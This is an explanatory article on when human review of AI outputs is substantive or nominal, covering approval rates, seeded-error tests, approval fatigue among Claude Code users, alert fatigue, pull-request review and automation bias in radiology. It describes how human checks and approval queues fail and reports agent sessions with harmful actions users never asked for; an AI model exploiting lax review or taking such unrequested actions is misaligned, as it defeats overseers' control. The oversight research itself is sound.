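# Human-in-the-loop designs in which people only approve what AI decides

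## What does a human in the loop do, and when is the role only nominal?

A human in the loop is a person whose approval, decision or possible intervention forms part of an otherwise automated process. Examples include a radiologist who signs a report that software wrote, a programmer who clicks "allow" before a coding agent runs a command, and an official who confirms a refusal that a model proposed. Lawmakers rely on such people, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. UK data protection law requires extra safeguards for automated decisions that lack meaningful human involvement.

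*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to three traditions. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human gives responses that train the system further. The first two assume that the person can recognise a bad action and stop it. The paper warns that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

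Suppose an AI system in a benefits office reads each claim with its payslips and tenancy papers, and drafts a decision with a paragraph of reasons. A caseworker sees the draft and can open the file behind it. She either approves the draft or rejects it and writes her own decision, and no decision reaches the claimant until she has done so. Most claims are simple. The office employs her for the others, such as those where income records conflict with what the claimant declared, or where nobody documented the claimant's hardship. Both examples come from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions.

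Two caseworkers could do this job and leave the same log, even if one opens the files and checks the reasons against them while the other only reads the name at the top and clicks approve. The second caseworker's review is nominal, meaning that it exists formally but almost nothing would change if the office approved every draft automatically. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, calls this "ceremonial review", and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls it "fictional human oversight".

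### Approving, monitoring and hearing appeals

The caseworker approves each output before it takes effect, which is what most people picture when they hear "human in the loop". The office could instead let the system issue decisions while a supervisor monitors them and can halt the system, which specialists often call "on the loop". It could also have an official decide a claim again only if the claimant objects.

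*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates case-by-case approval as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. It proposes reserving such approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. It also says that a person cannot approve every action of an AI agent that plans and acts across a long task.

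Monitoring picks up faults that are not visible in any single case. If the system refuses lone parents more often than comparable claimants, each refusal may look defensible on its own, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of cases. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches performance over many cases and can redesign or retrain the system. They add a compliance layer for people who enforce legal and contractual duties. People in all of these roles need a real power to stop the system. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions both the ability to disregard or reverse an output and a "stop" button or similar procedure for halting the system safely.

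An appeals process reviews only the decisions that claimants contest. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects employers that use automated recruitment tools to let candidates contest a decision and request human intervention, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. But a claimant who was paid too much has little reason to appeal. One who was wrongly refused may not know how or may fear being disadvantaged, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions against judging an appeal process by the number of cases it receives. It calls for evidence that a different judge re-examines the case. An appeals officer who only reads and reissues the system's reasons has as nominal a role as a caseworker who only clicks to approve its decisions.

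Which arrangement suits a task depends on three properties set out in *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026): whether a qualified person can inspect the output and spot a failure, whether someone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and what follows if the decision is wrong. A wrong date on a reminder letter is easy to spot and correct and does little harm, so an office can rely on monitoring. Wrongly refusing housing support can lead to an eviction before anyone corrects the error, so there is a strong case for having a person decide beforehand.

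### What a reviewer needs in order to decide

Wu and Ziems's white paper, which came out of a workshop of academics, companies and regulators on AI and the future of work, lists six conditions for AI to count as augmenting work. One is meaningful human control, which they say depends on the reviewer having competence, time, information and authority. The reviewer needs all four to understand what the system has done, dispute it and overrule it. From here on, substantive review means review by someone who has all four and can therefore reach and enforce a different decision.

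Competence means that the caseworker could decide the claim herself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that build and test software, requires the reviewer to be able to do the task unaided and to practise doing so on a schedule. A caseworker who never learned the housing rules can check a draft for little more than spelling and tone.

The time a reviewer has for each case can be calculated from the workload. A caseworker who clears 1,000 drafts in a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.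 The workshops were meant to collect ideas for better interfaces, so they illustrate the time pressure but did not measure its effect on accuracy.

A reviewer also needs information from outside the system under review. If the draft's summary of the file leaves out a landlord's letter, a caseworker who reads only that summary will find it consistent. Wu and Ziems give the example of a social survey in which an AI interviewer rephrases questions and chooses follow-ups as it goes. A researcher who signs off the results without seeing those choices cannot tell how the evidence was produced, so the signature provides little assurance.

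Management or software can undermine a human reviewer's authority. Between 2014 and 2019, the Polish employment service used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had the formal power to override the result. The EDPS reports that the advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. To test the software, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests following one proposed action through the approval step to see whether a rejection blocks every path to execution and whether a change to the action triggers a new request for approval. The author's own approval queue, built to reserve certain decisions for humans, failed this test.

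An earlier account divides the ground differently. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be the mitigation of risk and ask what a person must have to achieve it. They name four conditions:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it;
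- self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, the will to do the job for which the role exists.

Authority corresponds closely to causal power. Sterz and her co-authors exclude "pseudo-options" from causal power, such as a stop button that does not work or objections that a workplace ignores by default. The Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides had something close to a pseudo-option. Information falls under epistemic access. Competence and time are not on the list because the paper treats them as influences on the other conditions. Competence makes those conditions more likely, and time pressure undermines them, since a reviewer with seconds to react may neither understand the case nor manage to press the button.

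Self-control and fitting intentions have no direct counterpart in the white paper's four capacities. A caseworker may have training, time, the full file and the right to overrule, and still let her mind wander because the work is dull. Approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny over many similar requests, is a failure of self-control, and so in part is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion against other evidence. She may also not want to find errors. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against welfare records and issued debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the notices, but management rewarded volume over accuracy and many employees processed notices without proper review. Such targets reduce the time for review as well as the motive, so the case does not cleanly separate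 the two lists.

The white paper's four capacities are easier for an employer or auditor to work with, because an organisation can supply them and an outsider can check them. Sterz and her co-authors better explain why a well-equipped reviewer may still fail. On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a caseworker without the power to change a decision is not morally responsible for it, even though her name is on the letter.

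Neither list is enough to establish whether a particular reviewer is judging. Sterz and her co-authors leave open how much of each condition is enough, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that they offer no empirical validation of their framework as a universal test. A reviewer who is able to judge may also do so in only some cases, which makes the review substantive for those and nominal for the rest. The ICO's report on recruitment, *Meaningful human involvement*, describes a tool that marks job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review every score, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated decisions, although a person clicked on each. Most of the employers it dealt with believed that they were using such tools only to support decisions.

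### Why the approval rate cannot settle it

The approval rate, the share of AI outputs that the reviewer approves, is the figure that an office can read most easily from its logs. Its meaning depends on three other quantities. The AI error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the false-rejection rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. Then:

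- errors left after review = p(1 − c)
- outcomes changed by review = pc + (1 − p)f
- approval rate = 1 − pc − (1 − p)f

The first line counts the system's own errors that get past the reviewer, assuming that she replaces every wrong draft she catches with a right decision.

Suppose the benefits system drafts 1,000 decisions and 30 of them are wrong, so p is 3%. One caseworker rejects exactly those 30. A second rejects 30 drafts at random, without reading any. On average, 3% of the drafts the second caseworker rejects, or about one, will be wrong.

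| | Rejects the 30 wrong drafts | Rejects 30 drafts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate (c) | 100% | about 3% |
| False-rejection rate (f) | 0% | about 3% |
| Errors left after review | 0 | about 29 |
| Correct drafts rejected | 0 | about 29 |

Both caseworkers approve 97% of drafts and change 30 outcomes, so an office that tracks overrides will give them the same score. They differ in c and f. For the caseworker who rejects at random, the two rates are equal, which means she is no more likely to reject a wrong draft than a correct one. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring, also compares hits with false alarms, because a person who raises the alarm at everything catches every error without distinguishing errors from correct cases.

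An approval rate can still set an upper limit on c, the share of errors a reviewer catches. She cannot catch more errors than she rejects drafts, so c is at most the rejection rate divided by p. If the system errs in 3% of cases and she rejects 1%, she has caught at best a third of the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* takes the extreme case and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, however the process document describes the role. That holds only over a long enough run. At an error rate of 3%, a batch of 20 drafts contains no errors more than half the time, and a careful reviewer would then rightly approve the whole batch.

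Frequent rejection is not a good sign in itself either. *Just AI Governance* makes this point about correction rates and recommends case reviews alongside them, and Sterz and her co-authors mention people in badly designed jobs who overwrite outputs to feel needed. When errors are rare, false rejections can cancel the benefit of a high catch rate. A caseworker who catches 80% of the 30 wrong drafts and also rejects 3% of the 970 correct ones removes 24 errors but overturns 29 sound decisions. If each of those 29 ends in a wrong decision, the office sends out 35 wrong letters, compared with 30 if nobody reviewed the drafts. If a false rejection only causes a day's delay while a colleague looks again, her review is well worth having.

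Like the hiring manager who skipped the red candidates, a reviewer may check one kind of output carefully and approve the other without checking it. An average catch rate can hide this, so an office should calculate c separately for wrongful grants and wrongful refusals. If 10 of the 30 wrong drafts are grants and 20 are refusals, a caseworker who catches every wrongful grant and no wrongful refusal has a catch rate of 33%, but she protects no claimants from being wrongly refused.

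### How to find out whether anyone is judging

An approval log does not record p, c or f. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for assessing AI agents before companies deploy them, therefore treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or declare as an assumption. The most direct way to measure it is with seeded errors, known mistakes that the organisation places among the outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. The benefits office would take a claim with a settled right answer, alter the draft so that it reaches a wrong answer, put it in the queue looking like any other draft, and record what the caseworker does. The share of seeded errors that she rejects estimates c. The test also needs drafts known to be correct, because otherwise a caseworker who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

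The wrong draft must never reach a claimant. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) specifies test proposals that are materially incorrect but harmless, which the system blocks before they take effect. It adds that if human approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration or the company's policy states. Regulators have begun to recommend such tests. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes regularly injecting anomalies and recording how accurately and how fast operators respond, provided that the exercise harms neither the operators' performance nor the people concerned. The ICO's *Human review* lists, as one option, a "mystery shopping" exercise that uses deliberately misleading information.

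The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the system's own. A benefit award with an extra zero is easier to spot than a misapplied exception to the residence rule. If the system's errors are more like the second, a test made up of extra zeros will overestimate how many of them the reviewer catches. Caseworkers who know that a test is running this week may also read more closely than usual.

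Review time is weaker evidence, but the software already records it. It is most informative when compared with the difficulty of each case. A caseworker who reads the files will spend longer on a 40-page file with conflicting payslips than on a two-page renewal. If she spends six seconds on each, she has not read the long one, whatever she decided. Long review times prove less, because a draft can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

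The office needs blind second review to find the system's real errors. A second caseworker decides a sample of the claims from the files alone, without seeing the AI's draft or the first caseworker's decision, and the office then examines the disagreements. The sample must include approved drafts, because auditing only overrides would miss the errors that the first caseworker approved. A second caseworker who saw the draft might accept the same plausible mistake. The office can use this method to estimate both p and c, although the second caseworker will also make errors, and someone has to decide who was right.

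When errors are rare, an audit has to check many approvals to find them. If the first caseworker caught half of the 30 wrong drafts, 15 remain among about 985 approvals. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. A random 10% sample would contain one or two of the 15 on average, and about one such sample in five would contain none.

Seeded errors avoid that problem because the office decides how many there are, but small tests still give imprecise results. Suppose a caseworker catches 7 of 50 seeded errors. Her measured catch rate is 14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 26% (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions). The office can conclude that she misses most errors, but not that she is worse than a colleague who caught 12 of 50, whose interval is 14% to 37%. Even a reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 could still have a true catch rate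 as low as 84%. With 500 seeded errors and 70 caught, the interval narrows to between 11% and 17%. An office with ten caseworkers can reach 500 by giving each of them 50, but the result then describes the team and doesn't identify which caseworkers are reading the files.

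## Do people keep reading what they are asked to approve?

A catch rate measured at nine in the morning may not hold at four in the afternoon, after the reviewer has answered 200 requests and found nothing wrong. Some of the most detailed figures on this approval fatigue come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default for permission before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and that over time people stop paying close attention to them.

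A programmer tells a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent runs the test, installs a package, edits a file and runs the test again, and it may ask for approval at each step. Suppose she needs 20 seconds to read and judge a command, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous (both figures are invented for illustration). She would then spend about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous command. Approving takes one keystroke, and 999 times out of 1,000 nothing bad follows. Rejecting stops the work she wants finished, and she may have to tell the agent what to do instead.

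Mitchell and colleagues stress that the user of an agent pursues her own task while also overseeing the system that carries it out. Hospital staff describe a similar conflict in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. When one participant opened a patient's chart for a specific purpose, an alert about something else was not a priority.

Skipping the reading is sometimes reasonable. With the invented figures, it saves time whenever a dangerous command would take less than five and a half hours to fix, which may be true of a deleted scratch folder but not of a deleted customer database. From experience, the programmer has a fair idea of how often commands go wrong but very little idea of how bad the worst one would be, because it has not happened to her yet.

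### Rare errors are harder to find

Even people who are trying to find something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked observers to find a tool in cluttered images of overlapping photographs. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's article *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a wider gap in a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

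Neither training nor high stakes removes the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff, and *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports it for dangers on the road.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let observers correct their last response and found that many of the misses disappeared. On their account, people often notice the target but have already answered "nothing there" because they have fallen into a fast rhythm. Speed may not be the whole explanation, because slowing people down did not help in a later study. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven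 remedies, including forcing people to slow down, and only one raised detection. That remedy used bursts in which targets were frequent and observers received feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. The chance to correct a hasty answer would help only reviewers whose approvals have not yet taken effect. An office can hold a signed letter until the evening post, but an agent usually runs a command as soon as the user approves it.

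Spotting a tool in a picture is a different task from understanding a shell command or a benefit decision, so the percentages do not apply to approvals. If reviewers also miss a larger share of the AI system's errors when errors are rarer, then the share they catch, c, depends on the error rate, p, and falls as the system improves. The results can still get better. With Wolfe's figures, the errors left after review fall from 3.5% of cases to 0.3% as targets become rare, while the errors the reviewer catches fall from 46.5 per 100 cases to 0.7.

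The effect also complicates tests with seeded errors. If an office's system normally errs in 3% of drafts and the office plants 50 wrong drafts among 200, errors become far more common than usual. The test may then measure a higher catch rate than caseworkers reach in their normal work.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which an automated classifier handles most approvals, would become the default in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what was being evaluated. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor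 recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
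| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those it caught. Perhaps the 116 looked more harmless to both the testers and the classifier.

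Scrutiny also fell as testers answered more prompts. Those who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Users of Claude Code in normal work reject about 3% of all permission prompts. Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts, but if their rate was similar, then by the end of a long session they were hardly more likely to stop a dangerous command than a harmless one. Their review would then have been close to nominal.

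Anthropic sells the product that the experiment favours, and it chose the commands and the design. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, since the 95% interval for the testers' catch rate, by Wilson's method, runs from about 12% to 16%. The setting is a bigger worry, because testers who work in someone else's environment have no files of their own to lose and may click through prompts that they would read at home. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake might be subtle. Most programmers also probably meet fewer than one dangerous prompt per session, and the work on rare targets suggests that testers would catch a smaller share if such prompts were rarer. Some of these influences would lower the catch rate and others would raise it, and the experiment cannot show which are stronger.

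Because each tester met only one dangerous command, the 13.6% figure describes the group as a whole. It would be the same whether one tester in seven read every prompt and the others read none, or every tester read about one prompt in seven. The difference matters to an employer, who could assign careful readers to review in the first case but not in the second. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people. Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned the position of the dangerous prompt. If it did not, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, and part of the apparent fatigue would be a difference between people.

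Some evidence from real projects also suggests that people do not read every prompt they approve. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode the share was 2.4%. These users had their own work at stake, but they had also chosen their own settings. People may keep manual approval on for their riskiest projects, which would produce a gap even if they read every prompt.

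None of this evidence measures how well people can review actions when they read carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. In its earlier article on auto mode, it acknowledges that handing the decision to the classifier is arguably worse for a user who already checks each action carefully.

### Single commands and whole plans

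Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in production, which by itself is little evidence of whether they read them. The agent can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts, and the same users reject 39% of those plans, about 13 times the rate at which they reject single commands.

A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do with the user's project. She usually has an opinion about that. A command, such as one that changes file permissions, arrives in the middle of the work, and she may not know the technical details needed to judge it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* argues that plans move oversight from the individual step to the overall strategy, where users most want to exercise judgement.

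The 39% also doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. A user may reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind or prefers another library, and the agent may make more mistakes in plans than in commands. But the figure does show that people still say no, which counts against the idea that software users approve whatever appears on the screen. It also suggests that how much they are asked to approve at once affects whether they read it.

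People who approve a whole plan rather than each step can miss errors in the steps. A programmer who approves "remove the old test data" has not seen the command that will do it, and that command may point at the wrong database. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Approving a plan lets users judge its aim, but someone or something still has to check whether the individual steps depart from it.

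Many users have already stopped checking some commands before they run. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules cover general-purpose tools such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In these cases the commands run without a prompt, so users can't tire of reading prompts for them, and a log of approvals would not include them.

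### Warnings in the clinic

Doctors faced this problem long before programmers did. Medical records software warns them about drug interactions and reminds them of overdue vaccinations. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reviews research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. A careless doctor dismisses the software's warning instead of approving its decision, but doctors too face a stream of requests, few of which matter.

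"Alert fatigue" can mean that people have too much information to sort through, or that they grow used to an alert and stop noticing it. Ancker and her co-authors tested both ideas on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts from 2010 to 2013. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a given reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, while those below the median accepted 26.7%.

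Two results don't fit a simple explanation based on tiredness. Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept alerts. Responses also didn't generally fall as alerts aged. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak in responses and then a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who come late in the season have often been vaccinated elsewhere. But Ancker and colleagues mention an earlier study in which responses to one type of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so the evidence on habituation is mixed.

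Their measures could also miss the kind of fatigue that Anthropic's testers may have shown, because yearly visit counts and monthly acceptance rates would hide a lapse in the last hour of a crowded afternoon. The clinical data do support the idea that people learn which requests carry information. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode later copies of it for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first. They were probably often right, because a patient who declined a screening test in March may well decline it again in June. Ancker and her co-authors could not separate appropriate overrides from careless ones, so a high override rate is no better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate is. The study was also observational, so clinicians with many reminders may have differed in other ways from those with few.

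Cutting the caseload may therefore help a benefits office less than it hopes if the caseworker still has to answer the same uninformative question on every claim.

### When the output doubles

At software companies, a developer submits a set of proposed changes, called a pull request, and a colleague is supposed to read it before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this process at one mid-sized company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the order, and the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI.

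Total pull request volume grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed near 50%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

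A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing to criticise, but it is hard to believe that all the extra approvals did, since the number of reviews with comments did not change as the load doubled. The pressure came from volume, and reviewers do not seem to have approved code without scrutiny because a machine wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, those from AI were no less likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer from the first review to merging. Some of the decline was also due to company policy rather than fatigue, since late in the period the company began to route pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

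Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Perhaps the human reading that was lost had caught little that would later have been undone. AI reviewers may also have found the same faults, since the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%. Or the damage may take longer to show, for instance as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. He and her co-authors do not rule out any of these explanations. They take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects and outages. A merge rate is especially weak evidence when the reviewers who decide what to merge have become more lenient.

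The evidence from open-source projects, where anyone may propose a change, is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects for AI research and development and found that pull requests with traces of AI use were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts produced it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI tool closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although projects would presumably want to check outsiders' code more carefully.

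### Approving less and interrupting more

The strongest evidence against a general decline in attention also comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, six months before the tester study, compares users of Claude Code by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who have had about 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

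Anthropic concludes that these users have changed how they oversee the agent, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. On this reading, switching off the prompts can be a sign of judgement, because a programmer who knows what the agent does well can save her attention for the rest. In August the company treated much the same behaviour, broad standing rules and skipped checks, as a sign that users were approving prompts by reflex. Both explanations may be true of different users, but we can't tell those users apart from either set of figures.

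Part of the increase in interruptions follows from the setting itself, because users who have switched approval off can no longer object by rejecting an action and have to interrupt instead. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder, reports that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often. The people who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, since those who disliked the tool or had a bad accident with it may have stopped using it.

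Anthropic had its own model classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which is real supervision of the work. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Preventing harm was not among the common reasons, though some corrections may have had that effect.

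An interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show how often users catch harmful actions. To measure that, a researcher would have to turn the prompts off, let an agent begin a simulated action that looks harmful, and count how many users stopped it in time. The 1,053 testers were all answering prompts, so their results don't show how well users catch harmful actions without them. Timing would matter because a user who interrupts a minute late can usually restore an edited file but cannot recall a sent email.

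## Do reviewers notice when the AI is wrong?

Even a rested, conscientious reviewer on her first case of the day can approve a wrong answer because the system proposed it. This is called automation bias. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect someone who reads everything, because it changes how she weighs the evidence and where she thinks to look.

The idea of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, comes from aviation, where psychologists including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied it in the 1990s. In one study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

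Following wrong advice, as these pilots did, is an error of commission, while missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an error of omission. In the benefits office, a caseworker makes an error of commission when she accepts a draft that misapplies the residence rule, even though the tenancy papers are open in front of her. She makes an error of omission when the draft leaves out a disability supplement and she never checks whether the claimant qualifies. An office that tests its reviewers only by planting false statements in drafts will not learn how often they miss what a draft leaves out.

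Reviewers could make these errors for several reasons. They may anchor on the proposed answer and adjust too little. A system that has usually been right also gives them some reason to trust it this time. And they may want to save effort, because checking a draft properly can take nearly as much work as deciding the claim from scratch. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military explains the bias by how people divide their attention. People skip independent checks most often when they have a lot else to think about.

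### Radiologists who saw a wrong rating

The best-known medical experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes its design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

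| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the 12 cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated between two and three correctly on average, and very experienced ones between five and six. When the suggestions were right, the three experience groups scored almost the same. A hospital that saw only those cases could not tell which of its radiologists were able to judge cases correctly without relying on the AI.

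Every image came with a suggestion, so the table compares right advice with wrong advice and does not show how the radiologists would have done without any. Some of the gap must exist because right suggestions helped, as well as because wrong ones did harm. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the readings. He concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment cannot show how large the effect is in routine screening.

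Experience protected readers more fully in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, and on some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 in both conditions. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, this is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune to the AI's errors. The task may also have been easier to check than a BI-RADS category, which doesn't show a reader where to look, because the AI marked a particular blood vessel that an expert could examine and recognize as a harmless variation.

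People also defer to human experts in this way. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Cancers the AI did not mark

Errors of omission are harder to study because the reviewer has no wrong statement to accept or reject. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI.

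The readers' eyes also fixated less often and for a shorter time in these cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report for radiologists. That suggests many of them gave the tumour less attention in the first place, rather than looking at it and then dismissing it, much as Parasuraman and Manzey's account would predict. The study was small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than normal work would. But unlike the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, it compared the readers with their own unaided performance.

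### Physicians with a faulty chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

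Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group it came from. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group whose advice contained errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

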